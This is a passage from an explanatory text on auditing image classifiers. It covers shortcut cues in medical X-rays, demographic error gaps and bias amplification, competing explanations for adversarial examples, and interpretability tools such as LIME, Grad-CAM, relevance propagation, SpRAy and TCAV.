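|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The imbalance made the network look better on the usual test but perform worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. Removing the metal tokens from the images would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

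Early COVID-19 models had the same fault in a worse form, because developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that networks trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Some of their remaining performance may also have come from spurious cues, since a patient's sex or position in the scanner could correlate with the diagnosis in both the training data and the new hospitals' data. Even a test at a new hospital can therefore miss a spurious cue.

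The problem has continued since the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, warns that the problem also affects other diseases and network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, cite evidence that large pretrained models for tissue slides pick up traces of the scanner and the laboratory. Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

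### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a passport office uses a classifier to reject photographs of people with closed eyes. The office tests it on 1,000 photographs of people with open eyes, so every rejection is an error.

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 350 | 14 | 4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 120 | 6 | 5% |
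| Darker-skinned women | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 53 | 5.3% |

The overall accuracy is 94.7%. Splitting the results by gender gives error rates of 2.6% for men and 8.8% for women, and splitting them by skin tone gives 2.9% for lighter skin and 15% for darker skin. The classifier rejects almost a third of darker-skinned women, which is visible only when the results are split by both gender and skin tone. With 80 photographs, that rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but still clearly far above the others.

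Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found this pattern in commercial products in their 2018 audit *Gender Shades*. They tested three programs that label faces as male or female on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up in 2019 found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. An Amazon product that the first audit had not covered mislabeled about 31% of the darker-skinned women.

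Labelling a face by gender is a different task from recognising whose face it is. For face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many algorithms wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. All of these figures describe products from before 2020, not the systems on sale in 2026.

Researchers now apply the same method to groups of images unrelated to people's traits. *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (Yesmin, 2025) reports a mean accuracy of 78.3% for a small classifier. Accuracy was 92.3% for people in bright light against simple backgrounds and 60.4% for tables in dim light against cluttered backgrounds. The 60.4% figure is weak evidence because that combination made up 1.2% of the data, or about 13 of the 1,050 test images.

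The much larger study *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 CLIP-like models by *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. In one test, the models classify celebrities as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious cue, because few of the blond people in the data are men, and blond men are usually the worst group. In another test, the models classify cars as city or country types. The background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are both spurious cues.

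Larger models tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on the hair test and only 0.05 on the car test. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst group of cars, where guessing would give 50%. Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on their worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in other ways.

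### How a model amplifies an imbalance

A model can make an imbalance in its training data stronger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this for models that label both an activity or object in a picture and the gender of the person. Their bias score is the share of pictures with label o that show group g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over all groups g′

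Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures with both labels. The score b\* uses the training labels, and b̃ uses the model's predictions on new pictures. With |G| groups and |O| activities or objects, the mean amplification is:

(1 / |O|) · Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], over all pairs where b\*(o, g) > 1 / |G|

With two genders, the sum covers each label's more common gender. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the cooking pictures in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. The disparity that the paper's summary reports as growing from 33% to 68% is the gap between women and men in percentage points. The mean amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 kinds of object. For labels that were already at least 70% one gender, it was higher, at 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects.

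Amplification can arise simply because a model gives its best guess each time. Suppose 66% of the cooks are women, and the cook's gender is clear in half of the cooking pictures and hidden in the rest. The model gets the clear half right, so it answers "woman" for 66% of those pictures. In the hidden half, "woman" is the more likely answer, so the model gives it every time. Overall, it labels 83% of the cooks as women.

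Wang and Russakovsky found serious problems with the measure. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure counted ovens as linked to men. But about 71% of all the people in the dataset were men, so ovens were actually linked to women. When the model strengthened that link to women, the measure showed a reduction in bias.

The formula also doesn't distinguish errors in labelling objects from errors in labelling gender. The share of men in pictures labelled "keyboard" rose from 70% to 83% because the model labelled too many of the people with keyboards as men. It labelled keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, so the rise didn't come from seeing a man and guessing a keyboard. Overall, the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Resetting its threshold to give the right overall share cut the mean amplification for objects from 0.040 to 0.001.

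Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed separate scores for the effect of gender on the task label and the effect of the task on the gender label. Researchers have since extended the approach to several attributes at once and to image captions, according to *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025). None of these scores is a complete test of bias. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) notes that a model with zero amplification may still reproduce the bias in its data.

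### Harmful associations with groups of people

CLIP-like models can compare a picture with any text, so they can link a face with words that no classifier's list of labels would include. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) used standardised photographs of faces and a set of pleasant and unpleasant images to measure how strongly the models' internal representations linked social groups with pleasant or unpleasant content. It then compared these associations with the models' results when searching for images by text and for text by image. The biases in the representations carried over to the search results, though the study does not fully establish that one caused the other.

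Captions need another method, because a caption can be accurate and still repeat a stereotype. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses a measure called LIC, which trains a language model to guess a pictured person's demographic group from the caption alone. If the language model guesses better from a captioning model's captions than from human-written ones, the captioning model has added clues about the group. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* notes that the result can change with the choice of language model.

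### What counting errors can find

An auditor who has group labels can find unequal error rates by counting the errors in each group. Counting can also expose reliance on a spurious cue if the cue is labelled and the test set includes images where it suggests the wrong answer, such as images of blond men. Delzer and Bender warn that such labels are rarely available in practice and that the most informative groups often contain very few images.

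Researchers can sort errors by a cue only if someone has thought of that cue. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could tell emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They had to look through the images to notice that the emergency department's scans had inverted colours and distinctive text. An interpretation tool might have highlighted these differences sooner, and the researchers could then have checked them with a count.

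Harmful associations often don't show up as errors, since there is no correct answer to which face looks like a criminal's. An auditor can still count how often the model chooses the word "criminal" for each group, but must first think to test that word. Examining the model's internals can reveal associations that nobody thought to test, such as the one OpenAI found in CLIP between the Middle East and terrorism.

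Error counts also don't show why a classifier fails. A high error rate for darker-skinned women could come from underexposed photographs, too few training examples, or features that work poorly on their faces, and each cause needs a different fix.

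## Why small changes fool a classifier

Researchers still disagree about why a change too faint to see can alter a classifier's answer. One explanation is that the tiny effects of changing thousands of pixels add up. Another is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. The newest is that a network stores more features than its layers have dimensions, so disturbing some disturbs others. More than one could be true of the same network, but they lead to different advice about what an interpretation tool should show.

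### Tiny effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained their panda with simple arithmetic. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier computes the gap between its "panda" and "gibbon" scores as a weighted sum w·x, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker adds a change δ, the new gap is:

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

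The change in the gap therefore depends only on w·δ. With ε = 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps, a gradient-sign step lowers the gap by 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004 for each number in the image, or by about 6.0 across all 150,528. A gap of 3 would fall to −3, and the probability the classifier gives "panda" against "gibbon" would fall from 95% to 5%.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the gap, because about half of its effects raise the gap and half lower it. The remainder grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is typically √150,528 × 0.00004, or about 0.016. The aligned change moves the gap 388 times as much. This fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that networks withstand heavy noise but not a tiny deliberate change. The same reasoning explains why a single gradient step can be enough and predicts that attacks will transfer between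 networks that have learned similar weights.

The arithmetic is correct, but a deep network is only roughly linear near each image. A larger image also isn't necessarily easier to attack. Doubling its width and height gives four times as many numbers, but neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so the classifier can use weights a quarter of the size, and the aligned change still adds up to 6.0. The main limitation is that the calculation takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training puts so much weight on faint patterns.

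### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks use faint patterns because they help predict the label. Suppose a task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a pattern gives each image a number f(x). The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

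Suppose a fine texture measures 0.02 in the average dog picture and −0.02 in the average cat picture, and an attacker can move it by 0.05 either way. The attack can lower the texture's average agreement with the label from 0.02 to −0.03, so the texture is useful but not robust. One such texture is weak evidence, but a network can combine thousands of them, and nothing in training favours the patterns that people use.

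To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image in CIFAR-10, picked one of the ten labels at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then labelled the altered image with the new label. Most of these labels would look wrong to a person, who would see a dog labelled "ship" and a truck labelled "frog". A new network trained only on these altered images gave 63.3% of ordinary test images their true labels. Random guessing gets 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%.

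In a second, harsher version, each class always received the next label on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from what people can see would call every dog in the test set a frog. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned what frogs look like from the faint alterations rather than from the dogs. On this view, attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data find the same hidden patterns.

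The experiment drew several objections. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that in the random version the alterations also carried traces of robust patterns, which could account for part of the 63.3%. The version with shifted labels mostly avoids this problem because its visible content points to the wrong answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. Networks trained on those images did not learn the real classes, so at least some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a new network can learn a fair amount from another network's ordinary mistakes.

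Wallace's objection is the hardest to answer, because the altered images were made using a network that had already learned the true classes. The experiment clearly shows that what this network learned can pass to a new network through changes people can't see. It is weaker evidence about what the changes contain. They could be simple patterns present in natural photographs or a by-product of how the first network stores what it learned.

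### Features that share space

The superposition account takes up that last possibility. The activations of a layer with d neurons place each image at a point in a space of d dimensions. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. If there are M features with directions v₁ to v_M, each of length 1, and feature i is active with strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are:

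h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

A later layer can read the strength of feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. Since vⱼ·vⱼ = 1, this gives:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. The directions can all be at right angles, which makes the sum zero, unless there are more features than dimensions. Then some directions have to overlap. A network can still work despite this overlap because any one picture contains few of the features, and a negative constant in the next layer can cancel small false readings.

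Suppose 100 other features each overlap with a "gibbon" feature by 0.1, and the next layer ignores readings below 0.6. An ordinary picture of a panda fully activates five of the 100, which gives a false "gibbon" reading of 5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which the layer ignores. If an attacker then raises all 100 features by 0.1, this adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. The reading rises from 0.5 to 1.5, as if the picture clearly showed a gibbon. Small changes add up in the same way as in the linear classifier, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

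The false readings feed into the next layer, where the same thing can happen again. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) saw this kind of gradual build-up in a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator to turn each layer's activations back into a realistic digit, then gave these digits to the classifier. The classifier correctly labelled 52.6% of the digits rebuilt from the first layer, but only 9.9% of those rebuilt from the fourth. This result would fit any explanation in which errors grow from layer to layer, not just superposition.

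In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the account more directly. They used small artificial networks adapted from a 2022 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when most of them are usually absent, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. They attacked each network by changing its input by 10% of the average input's length, in the direction that most damaged the reconstruction.

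More superposition generally meant more damage from attacks, although the damage dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then tried adversarial training, with half of each network's training loss coming from attacked inputs. The networks became more resistant and packed in fewer features. The ordinary network that the researchers examined closely had about twice the average interference of its adversarially trained counterpart. But adversarially trained networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters too.

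The evidence from a real classifier is weaker. Nobody can yet count the features in ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, so Gorton and Lewis assessed superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few active features at a time, and measured the remaining error. The error was lower for versions of ResNet18 with stronger adversarial training, which suggests less superposition. This isn't conclusive, because activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to approximate, even if the features overlapped just as much.

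The ResNet18 test also examined only one direction of the relationship. Training the network to resist attacks lowered its measured superposition, but the researchers had no way to lower superposition in a real network and see whether attacks became harder. They found that a repeated attack increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would produce such an increase, but an autoencoder might also need more features to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

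### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by calculating what an attack should look like. They started with an artificial task in which each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. The correct answer can therefore be recalculated after any change to the inputs. The network had to pass everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

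For this network, an attacker can calculate the best change of a given size directly from the weights. The attacker changes each input in proportion to how much its direction in the narrow layer lines up with the wrong class's direction minus the right one's. Attacks found by gradient search had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this predicted change, on a scale where 1 is identical and random changes score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

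The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to appear together in a strong, regular pattern, the networks arranged them in almost the same way, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to the training data, but Stevinson and colleagues add that a pattern is fragile only if the network stores it in a direction that interferes with the decision, so the same pattern could be safe in another network.

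Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on ordinary photographs, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps in the final layer predicted these side effects well when the ten classes had to share two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when they had ten dimensions (0.16).

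The researchers measured only successful attacks, so networks without this crowding could still be fooled. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but not necessary for it. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes. ResNet18 has 512 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and at about that ratio the correlation was 0.42 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Interference in the final layer probably explains part of how real classifiers fail, though earlier layers may be more crowded.

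### Does it matter if neurons have one job?

Some of the original evidence for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata disputed this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron detects a V-shaped outline and also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

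Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The more widely quoted estimate, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, comes from studying a language model and counts positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also studied language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

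Mixed neurons and superposition are different, however. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and one feature raises both neurons while the other raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the two feature directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Superposition can also occur without mixed neurons. The vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained have 1,536 neurons in each block, which add their outputs to a shared stream of 384 numbers. Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, their 1,536 output directions could not all be at right angles in 384 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the shared stream of language models, but not in their neurons.

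One of Cammarata's findings counts against the superposition account. In smaller versions of the improved InceptionV1, neurons responded to broader categories, such as all kinds of car, rather than to unrelated things. If other classifiers do the same when space is limited, they may store fewer overlapping features than the account implies. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK. A useful test would be to attack the improved network with adversarial examples. If they fool it as easily as the original, mixed neurons were not the main problem.

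### Why adversarial training makes gradients readable

A heatmap made from an ordinary network's pixel gradient often looks like coloured static. After adversarial training, the gradient tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object. A linear classifier shows why. If an attacker can change every number by up to ε, the worst-case gap in favour of the correct class is:

y(w·x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|

Each weight now carries a fixed penalty of ε times its size. With ε = 0.004, a weight of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.00004. If its pixel differs from the overall average by only 0.002 in the helpful direction, the weight adds 0.00002 to the gap, less than the penalty, so it isn't worth keeping. If the pixel differs by 0.1, the weight adds 0.001, far more than the penalty. Training therefore tends to remove weights from faint patterns and keep them where the classes differ visibly.

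The same reasoning fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since the patterns that training removes are the ones that are useful but not robust. Superposition adds a second reason for the static. Taking the gradient of the reading of feature j gives:

∇(vⱼ·h) = ∇aⱼ + Σ (vⱼ·vᵢ) ∇aᵢ

The heatmap for one feature is therefore that feature's own picture plus a faint copy of the picture for every feature that overlaps with it. A few hundred unrelated pictures laid on top of each other would look much like noise. If adversarial training reduces the overlaps, the feature's own picture should become visible.

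Adversarial training makes gradients more readable, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, either because the network gives up evidence that was helping it or, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, because it has to store fewer features. It also would not remove the network's reliance on the date stamp in the fox photographs, because the stamp changes pixels by far more than 0.004. An auditor might find the stamp easier to spot in the cleaner heatmap, but that heatmap describes only the adversarially trained network. The ordinary network already in use may rely on other cues.

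### What a tool would have to show

If tiny effects add up, ranking pixels or features by importance helps little. In the panda example, a tool that marked 1% of the numbers would capture only 0.06 of the 6.0. A tool would have to show the combined effect of a whole pattern and compare it with the effect of random noise of the same strength.

If networks rely on patterns that people can't see, making a tool's display look more natural could mislead people. The generator that Zheng and colleagues used can draw only realistic images, so an attacked 0 that slowly turns into a 6 may look more meaningful than the activations behind it. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the model is also trained differently.

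An auditor with a tool that separated features in superposition could also measure how much they overlap, and so predict which small changes would combine into a false reading before anyone attacked the network. The auditor would need the overlaps as well as the features, because each feature can look harmless on its own. Stevinson and colleagues could read the overlaps directly from the weights in the final layer because every direction there belongs to a known class. Earlier layers have no such labels, so the auditor must first find the features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and the prediction will leave out any that the auditor misses.

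## Finding bias with heatmaps and concept tests

Many learned biases depend on something a person can see and name, such as a date stamp, snow or someone's gender. Heatmaps and concept tests are better suited to finding these biases than to finding faint adversarial patterns. An auditor can draw a heatmap without suspecting a specific bias, but has to think of a concept before testing for it.

### Hiding parts of the picture

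LIME, the tool that showed a text classifier was relying on the word "Posting", also works on images. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can use it without seeing the classifier's weights. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out a random selection, and records the probability the classifier gives to the label being explained. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible. The heatmap shows the patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model.

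Let x be the original picture, z a version with some patches hidden, and z′ a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one. If f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the weights w that minimise:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)², summed over all the altered versions

The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows, so versions close to the original count most. A cap on the number of patches (ten in the paper's photograph example) keeps the result readable.

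Suppose a photograph of a husky has two patches, the snow and the dog. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.80 when only the snow is, 0.10 when only the dog is, and 0 when neither is. Weights of 0.80 for the snow and 0.10 for the dog fit all four results exactly, and LIME highlights the snow because its weight is larger.

In a real network, the effect of one patch often depends on which others are visible, so no set of weights fits exactly. LIME can measure the fit, and an auditor should ignore heatmaps where it is poor. Hiding patches also cannot reveal some cues. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which hiding patches cannot explain because the tone covers the whole picture. LIME was also slow, taking about ten minutes per picture for Google's Inception network in 2016.

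Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made their well-known husky and wolf classifier faulty by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's heatmaps.

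| | Before heatmaps | After heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The heatmaps probably helped a lot, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them. The cue was large and easy to recognise, and nearly half of the students had already thought of it. Since the researchers planted the fault, the experiment can't show how often LIME finds accidental ones.

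### Weighting feature maps by gradients

For convolutional networks, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a much faster tool. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map A_k records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average rate at which the class score y would rise if the map's activations rose:

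α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all Z positions (i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

heatmap = max(0, Σ α_k A_k), summed over all maps k

Suppose one map responds to long hair and another to stethoscopes, and their weights for "nurse" are 0.5 and −0.2. A position where the hair map has an activation of 4 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. A position where the stethoscope map has an activation of 3 gets −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which is set to zero. The heatmap for "nurse" therefore marks the hair.

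Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass per image, so an auditor can run it on a whole dataset. But its heatmaps are coarse. For VGG16, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, too few to outline a thin object or a small tag.

An auditor also has to choose which class to draw the map for. Selvaraju and colleagues adversarially altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The maps for the dog and cat classes still marked the right animals. A map for the correct label can look sensible even when the network has predicted another label, so the auditor should always draw one for the predicted label.

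In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on held-back pictures from the same search engine but scored 82% on the final test. The heatmaps often marked the face and hairstyle, and the network had labelled several female doctors "nurse" and several male nurses "doctor". In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

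The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, and its example heatmaps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The retraining is better evidence than the heatmaps, which couldn't show which features of the faces mattered. But the paper gives no error rates by gender, so the eight-point gain doesn't show how much of the bias remained. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have revealed the imbalance, and the heatmaps were useful mainly because they gave the researchers a reason to count.

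A bias score computed directly from the heatmaps, without the count, can greatly overestimate the bias of an unbiased model when the heatmaps are imperfect. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) found this when it tested such a score on images of doctors and nurses.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are imperfect partly because it averages the gradients across each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two locations, both with an activation of 2, and their gradients are 3 and −1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 6 and −2, so the second location counts against the class. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives both locations a value of 2. HiResCAM avoids this by leaving out the averaging.

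Selvaraju and colleagues also compared their heatmaps with the change in score when they masked parts of each picture. The average rank correlation over 2,510 pictures was 0.254. This was higher than for the older methods they tested, but still weak, so one Grad-CAM map gives an auditor only limited evidence.

### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score f(x) among the pixels so that the shares R_p add up to the score:

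Σ R_p = f(x), summed over all pixels p

It starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron j passes its share R_j to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them contributed. If z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, then:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

Suppose the "horse" score is 10, with 8 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Three quarters of A's input came from a tag in the corner and the rest from the animal, while all of B's input came from the animal. The tag's share of the score is then 6, and the animal's is 2 + 2 = 4.

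Relevance propagation gives finer detail than Grad-CAM and, unlike a gradient, accounts for the whole score. However, it requires full access to the model, and the user has to choose a version of the rule for each kind of layer. That choice affects the heatmap.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used heatmaps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older method that summarises small patches of the image in a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and applies a linear classifier to it. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums.

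Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the older classifier and the network recognized horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60. A score of 100 would mean that every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one. But the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often marked the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag from the same website. Nobody had reported the tag, although the dataset had been in use for almost a decade.

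The researchers then removed the tag from an example picture, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also classified a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added the tag to the picture. Removing the tag hardly affected the network. This case is far stronger evidence for heatmaps than the husky experiment, because the fault arose by accident, the heatmap highlighted one small object, and an edit confirmed that the object mattered.

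Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings across a whole class. They divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it. The older classifier had high ratios for boats and aeroplanes because it used water and sky, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The network's ratios were mostly low but rose for chairs, dining tables and sofas. These often appear together, so the network had learned to treat one as evidence for another. An auditor can use high ratios to choose which classes to inspect, but still has to decide whether the outside evidence is legitimate.

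### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A person can study a few dozen heatmaps closely, but that sample may not include any pictures with a cue that affects one picture in fifty. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore built SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at a few from each group.

SpRAy shrinks every heatmap of a class to the same small size, such as 20 by 20, and links each one to those most like it. It stores the links in a matrix W, whose entries are 1 for linked pairs and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts W from a diagonal matrix D that holds each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if six heatmaps form two separate triangles, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Real groups usually have some links between them, so SpRAy looks for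 a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

For the older horse classifier, SpRAy found four strategies:

- the horse and rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because they mostly sorted by scene and colour.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use to recognise them. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

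SpRAy works best when a cue stays in one place, as the tag and the borders do. A cue that moves around the picture produces less similar heatmaps, which are less likely to form a group. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in 2026 on small datasets with very strong spurious cues and found that it performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. These hard conditions are common in medicine, where an auditor would most want the tool to work.

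### Testing a named concept

Gender, race and texture have no fixed place in a picture, so a heatmap cannot isolate them. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the concept test that Kim and colleagues introduced, measures their influence inside the network:

1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as women, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction v at right angles to its boundary points towards the concept.
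3. For each picture of the class under test, compute how fast the class score h would change if the layer's activations moved along v. This directional derivative is S = ∇h · v.
4. Report the share of pictures for which S is above zero.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the direction for "female" is v = (0.6, 0.8). For one picture of an apron, the gradient of the "apron" score is (2, −1), so S = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. For another, the gradient is (−1, 0.5), so S = −0.2. If S is positive for 78 of 100 apron pictures, the TCAV score is 0.78. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a picture with an S of 0.001 counts as much as one with an S of 40.

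Any set of pictures produces some direction, even a random one, so the score needs a check. Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier again and again, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They then test whether the average score differs reliably from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. With 500 runs and Kim and colleagues' correction for testing two hypotheses, a concept passes at the usual 5% level if t is above about 2.2 or below about −2.2. If the scores average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.10, t is about 63 and the concept passes. If they average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.30, t is about 0.7 and the concept fails.

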